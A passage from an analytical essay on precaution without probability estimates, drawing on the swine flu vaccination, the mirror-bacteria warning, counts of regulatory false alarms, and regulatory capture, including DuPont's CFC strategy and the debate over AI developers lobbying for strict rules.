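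At 2%, a government that valued life highly might still have vaccinated people, at least until it learned of the side effect. But it would have had to make that choice on the evidence available in October. Neustadt and Fineberg fault the officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for not preparing to reconsider. In February 1977, Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, made a more limited decision, releasing vaccine for high-risk groups after an outbreak of a different flu strain in a Miami nursing home.

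Hansen and Tickner think it is "not at all obvious" that the original decision was wrong, given what scientists knew. The outcome alone can't show that it was wrong, because precautions against dangers with a 10% probability will turn out to be unnecessary nine times out of ten, even if every decision to take them was sound.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some researchers had begun early work towards it.

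In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their argument is theoretical. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium, and an infection could then grow unchecked. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Many of the viruses and predators that attack ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack a mirror one, which could help it spread like an invasive species.

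Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections from mirror bacteria in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They give no probability, but they are more confident about some steps than others. They call it likely that the bacteria would evade many immune defences, but only plausible that they would grow outside a laboratory.

The warning has more support than "cannot rule out" suggests. Its 38 signatories include specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and some had considered making mirror bacteria a long-term goal. Most say they at first doubted the danger. People who argue against their own research plans are less likely to exaggerate for personal advantage, though they can still be wrong.

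They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones designed not to survive outside a laboratory, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also want controls on some precursors. Research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, would continue without new restrictions, as would much of the work on synthetic cells.

They argue that little would be lost by not making mirror bacteria, which might be useful for manufacturing mirror molecules or as living treatments, because other methods exist for both purposes. They don't put a price on the loss. Their judgment that the benefits are limited also lacks error bars, since it is a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist. Enforcement would add costs, particularly if officials had to check orders from laboratories doing harmless work.

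### Responses and disagreements

Several signatories helped plan meetings in France, Britain and Singapore in 2025 to scrutinise their findings. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, lists further steps in 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences in some scenarios. In July, RAND proposed a strategy for ensuring that nobody creates mirror life, and in September the National University of Singapore hosted an international conference.

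None of these warnings, proposals or discussions binds a laboratory. The Economist has urged countries to agree not to fund the creation of mirror organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders.

Scientists disagree more about the size of the danger than the warnings might suggest. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers noted that the reversed structure could help a bacterium evade the immune system but could also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues themselves accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at using many natural nutrients. Nobody has observed a complete mirror organism, so it is unknown whether these disadvantages would outweigh the advantage of evading the immune system.

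There is less dispute about the organism itself. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. But HuffPost Greece's *Mirror Life* describes the subject as dividing scientists around the world. Both can be accurate, since people who agree about the organism may disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban such research or at least heavily restrict it. Chemists developing mirror-image drugs have an interest in which research is restricted.

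### Comparing the two precautions

| | Swine flu vaccination | Not creating mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | None, though advisers privately thought 2–20% | None |
| Cost | About $225 million, plus illness and deaths from side effects | Lost benefits that the signatories call limited, plus enforcement |
| Time before the danger | Months | Probably at least a decade |
| Can people reverse the precaution? | They can store vaccine but can't undo an injection | They can lift the ban later |
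| Stopping rule | None agreed in advance | Compelling evidence of safety |

The restraint on mirror bacteria is easier to justify without a probability. It comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions for maximin, since nobody has reliable odds, the worst case is unacceptable, and the signatories believe little would be lost. It also preserves option value, because scientists could build the organism later but might never be able to remove it from the environment.

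The restraint's break-even probability could be very low. Suppose it costs $10 billion in lost benefits and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. It would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster without it was above one in 5,000. If the lost benefits were $1 trillion, the break-even probability would rise to 2%. Supporters still have to argue that the chance is above the break-even figure, and that laboratories in every country would comply closely enough to halve it.

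The longer timescale also makes it more practical to learn first. In Think Global Health, two of the signatories estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away. In the meantime, researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which doesn't require making a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest this research and say governments should regularly review the controls as science progresses.

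Their stopping rule is better than none, but it is vague. They would change their minds if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, but they don't say which results would count or who would judge them. A panel could name experiments on immune responses now and say which results would justify relaxing the controls. It should also say which results would justify tightening them, or the reviews might only ever relax them.

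### Four false alarms out of 88

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. The European Environment Agency had asked industry representatives for examples when preparing its first volume, but got no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles.

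To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% to 95%, that the risk didn't exist. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Judgment | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 |
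| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 |
| Real false alarm | 4 |

The four were the swine flu programme, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Ozone depletion was also among the 88, and Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk.

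They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. The first claim goes further than their sample allows. Four of the 88 complaints from critics met a strict definition of a false alarm, but this doesn't measure the share of precautions that proved unnecessary. The sample leaves out regulations that nobody complained about, and a critic who made many weak complaints would make false alarms look rarer. If we count only the cases judged to be either real risks or false alarms, the share of false alarms rises from about 5% to 12.5%. Mazur's share was 42%, but he judged warnings whether or not governments had acted on them.

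The definition also leaves out many expensive mistakes. If a rule costs $1 billion and prevents one death, the risk was real, so the rule doesn't count as a false alarm. A public scare that changes people's behaviour without any regulation doesn't count either. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella after a small 1998 study suggested that the vaccine was linked to autism, and large studies later failed to find a link. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because no government restricted the vaccine.

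Counting mistakes gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. The saccharin decision required a label, while the swine flu programme led to deaths. The restrictions on food irradiation may have cost more money than either. By one official estimate, irradiating 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Over ten years, that would be more than twice the cost of the swine flu programme. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene might achieve the same result, and they acknowledge that nobody has complete estimates of the costs and benefits. They also say the false alarms had some benefits, such as the disease surveillance system the government built in 1976.

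The benefits lost to precaution are hard to count because nobody sees them. Some critics argue that fear of nuclear accidents stopped the United States from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that rising costs had already reduced reactor orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that radioactive waste was a separate concern. Whichever side is right, counting false alarms can't measure what those reactors would have been worth.

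A successful ban might never qualify as a false alarm under this definition, even if the technology would have been harmless. Researchers showed that irradiated food was safe to eat by irradiating food and testing it. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, or an AI system much more capable than people, scientists may never have the evidence to say with high confidence that it would have been safe.

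## Who gains from unquantified risk claims

If nobody can prove that a precaution was unnecessary, people who profit from it can defend it indefinitely. This worry is part of a wider one about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to control.

The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An essay in ProMarket says he overclaimed, and Stigler allowed exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He also argued that firms often prefer rules to cash because a subsidy draws new firms into the industry to share it, while a rule can keep them out. For example, when he wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

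One of Stigler's examples shows how an industry can capture regulation that addresses a genuine public concern. Heavy lorries damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. But Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station and only 7,000 if it served two or more. The number of stations makes no difference to the road, but it matters to the railway because a lorry that runs between two stations competes with the trains.

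### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how a moral cause and a commercial interest can support the same rule. Baptists want a law that closes bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it shuts their competitors for a day. Politicians can please both groups while talking only about the moral cause.

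Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care most about the details. They support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. Similarly, a 1977 American law required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, because it removed the main advantage of low-sulphur coal.

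Directional claims are especially easy to exploit. Suppose regulators know only that a factory chemical makes cancer more likely. A company with a patent on a filter that removes 99% of the chemical will say that the rule should require 99%, while a company whose older filter removes half will say that half is enough. The directional claim supports both. If regulators knew how many deaths each tonne caused, anyone could work out how many more deaths the stricter rule would prevent and compare that with its price. Without such a figure, the company with the better lobbyist may win, and outsiders can't tell how much the rule protects the public and how much it merely adds to that company's profits.

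The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to every feature of a rule. Outsiders can spot details that have nothing to do with the harm, even without an estimate of its size. For example, anyone can see that the number of railway stations is irrelevant to road damage. It is much harder to tell whether a rule that addresses the right harm is too strict or too weak.

### DuPont changes sides

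The chemical company DuPont took both sides of the argument over CFCs. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the science. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

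*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports DuPont's estimate that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. The estimate covered the whole trade, but the bills before Congress would have banned CFCs only in spray cans. Companies usually know their costs long before scientists can measure a new risk, so a demand for numbers tends to favour the companies.

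DuPont was also looking for substitutes. It identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. But Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of the company's strategy, found that its spending on substitutes fell from $3–4 million a year in the 1970s to nothing in the early 1980s. By then, forecasts of ozone loss had fallen and the Reagan administration was reluctant to impose new rules. Richard Heckert, who became DuPont's chairman, later explained that customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were available.

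In June 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, two DuPont scientists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and by September the company publicly supported a worldwide limit, though it still opposed deep cuts. The campaign paper *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which Heckert told senators that there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. Later that month an international panel published its findings on that contribution, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

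### Was it the profit?

DuPont said that it had followed the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science was the only reason. The American aerosol ban had left manufacturers with too much capacity, and CFCs were barely profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were so hard to make that few firms could compete. At five times the price, a company could lose 60% of its volume and still double its revenue. But customers would pay that much only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market.

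Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, so the reason can't be that they were about to expire, as many people say.

The profit motive explains why DuPont could easily shift to supporting limits on CFCs better than it explains the timing. DuPont had known about HFC-134a for ten years, and its margins on CFCs had been poor for about as long. The new factors in 1986 were the ozone hole, renewed growth in CFC use and the prospect of strict American rules that would not bind foreign competitors. DuPont's claim that it acted on hard evidence doesn't fit the dates either, because it supported a limit in 1986, before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the hole. It raised its research on substitutes to the company's normal level only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which guaranteed a market for them.

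DuPont also had little to lose. Smith puts its CFC sales at about $600 million, 2% of its total sales, and its after-tax operating income from CFCs in the early 1980s at 3% of those sales. That implies about $18 million a year. Most likely, the evidence and the threat of regulation persuaded DuPont to act, and it could afford the loss.

### What an interested backer proves

DuPont had a financial interest in denying the danger to the ozone layer in 1975 and in acknowledging it in 1988, but the chemistry of ozone destruction was the same in both years. A backer's interest is a reason to discount what the backer says, but not a reason to believe the opposite. If a company would warn of a danger whether or not it existed, the warning is not evidence either way, and someone who put the probability of the danger at 3% before the warning should still put it at 3% afterwards.

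Maxwell and Briscoe go further and recommend that regulators look for alliances of "the green and the greedy", because firms that expect to gain from a good rule can help get it passed. In this case the alliance made it easier to agree on a worthwhile treaty.

But allies with a financial interest need scrutiny on the details, because a company can be right that an old product is dangerous and still be a poor judge of what should replace it. In 1990 DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though less. It told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready, but Congress limited HCFCs anyway. In 2017 Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, met the head of the EPA about its newest coolants. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours wanted help promoting them and holding off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

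### The charge against AI developers

Critics say the leading AI developers talk about catastrophe to win strict rules, such as licensing, which these companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would suffer most, because they can't control what users do with a model after release.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), cite several people who raised the issue of capture in 2023, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models; and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which released them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests, though, as with DuPont, those interests don't determine whether the accusation is true.

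*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a version of the charge that doesn't require bad faith. Lawmakers in a hurry turn to people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the dominant companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that other groups could also try to use a central AI regulator. Lawyers, teachers, health-care businesses and media companies stand to lose if AI does their work, so they too might benefit from a safety rule.

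Developers can answer that they have accepted costs themselves, including the pauses of 2026. Giving up revenue is better evidence of belief than giving a speech, but it isn't conclusive, because Amodei also wants rules that bind every leading company, and these could preserve the leaders' positions by slowing everyone down. DuPont likewise supported the ozone treaty only once American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. A company might ask for such rules out of sincere concern that rivals would exploit its caution, or simply to hold rivals back. The details of the rules it supports are more revealing, particularly whether the costs would fall mainly on itself.

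### What researchers have found

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than excessive ones. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss and how, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the events of the past two years.

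Later work also finds more pressure against regulation than for it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026). The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. They also describe an industry-funded political committee that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. News articles are not a representative sample of lobbying, and the study doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs.

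Public comments on proposed rules leave a better record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that American agencies received on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. It provides little evidence about private meetings, or about agenda-setting, which can happen before an agency asks for comments.

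None of these studies can establish whether a particular AI rule is captured. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match one group's wishes without being captured. A strict licensing system would be against the public interest if the risk of catastrophe were negligible, but might be prudent if the risk were 10%. People who call such a system captured are therefore judging the size of the risk, and they usually don't give error bars either.

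### Capture in favour of waiting

Companies can also exploit uncertainty to prevent regulation. In 1979 DuPont dismissed every estimate of ozone depletion as resting on "uncertain projections", according to a Greenpeace paper. In his 1988 letter, Heckert similarly treated the lack of a measurement as a reason not to make dramatic cuts.

Delay cost DuPont little. The company spent about $1 million a year on atmospheric research over the decade from 1972, compared with the roughly $18 million a year implied by its later CFC income. The research was real and scientists needed it, but a company that profits while a question stays open has little reason to say what answer would be good enough.

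Companies that want to delay regulation have sincere allies too. Scientists may honestly want better data, and Narayanan and Kapoor have principled reasons for asking governments to justify restrictions on AI. The companies can repeat these arguments without sharing the motives. This doesn't refute the arguments, but demanding error bars changes which companies benefit without protecting against regulatory capture.

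*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by a former official, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. A company could stress safety to one president and national strength to the next while asking both for the same exemption.

### Safeguards that need no probability

Even when nobody can estimate the risk, governments can make capture harder, for example by removing the profit. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall that CFC producers would otherwise have made as limits on CFCs reduced supply. The tax reduced the reward for supporting the limits without weakening them. If governments ever rationed permission to train powerful AI models, they could auction the permits instead of giving them to existing companies. Support from a company that expected no windfall would also be more informative.

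Size thresholds address a different advantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that rules can improve safety and still favour large firms, which cope better with high fixed costs. A $20 million AI audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $40 million. Exempting small companies solves this, but a small company might still build something dangerous. A threshold based on a model's measured abilities would track the danger more closely. Companies will lobby over any threshold. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

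Independent auditors can check claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust, but an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours private governance partly because a central regulator is open to capture, but Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the bodies through which industry can exert influence. A public body could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, and the auditors could publish their findings. Excluding all industry experts would be a mistake. The only industry member of the panel that reported on ozone in March 1988 worked for DuPont, and he helped persuade the company to stop producing CFCs.

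Regulators should also publish their reasons for each important detail, not just for the rule as a whole. Officials in Texas would have struggled to explain in writing why a lorry's weight limit depended on railway stations. Published reasons can still be a formality. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

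An expiry date makes lawmakers defend a rule again after a few years, which helps if companies or campaigners have used a weak claim to get a strict rule. But it also gives the best-organised group another chance to win. Firms that profit from the rule will lobby to renew it, and firms that pay for it need only block a vote. That may be acceptable when the harm is reversible, but for a possible catastrophe it would be safer to keep the rule in force until an independent panel has reported and lawmakers have voted on the report.

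Stated conditions for repeal are more demanding, because someone has to decide in advance what evidence would count. In the 1970s, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if "credible" or "reputable" evidence showed a threat to health, but it didn't say which measurements would qualify, and it remained the judge of whether the evidence was good enough. It took more than a decade to decide that it was. As with mirror bacteria, a condition for lifting a limit on AI should say which results would count. Somebody other than the developers should judge those results, and the same rules should apply to a company's promise to stop.
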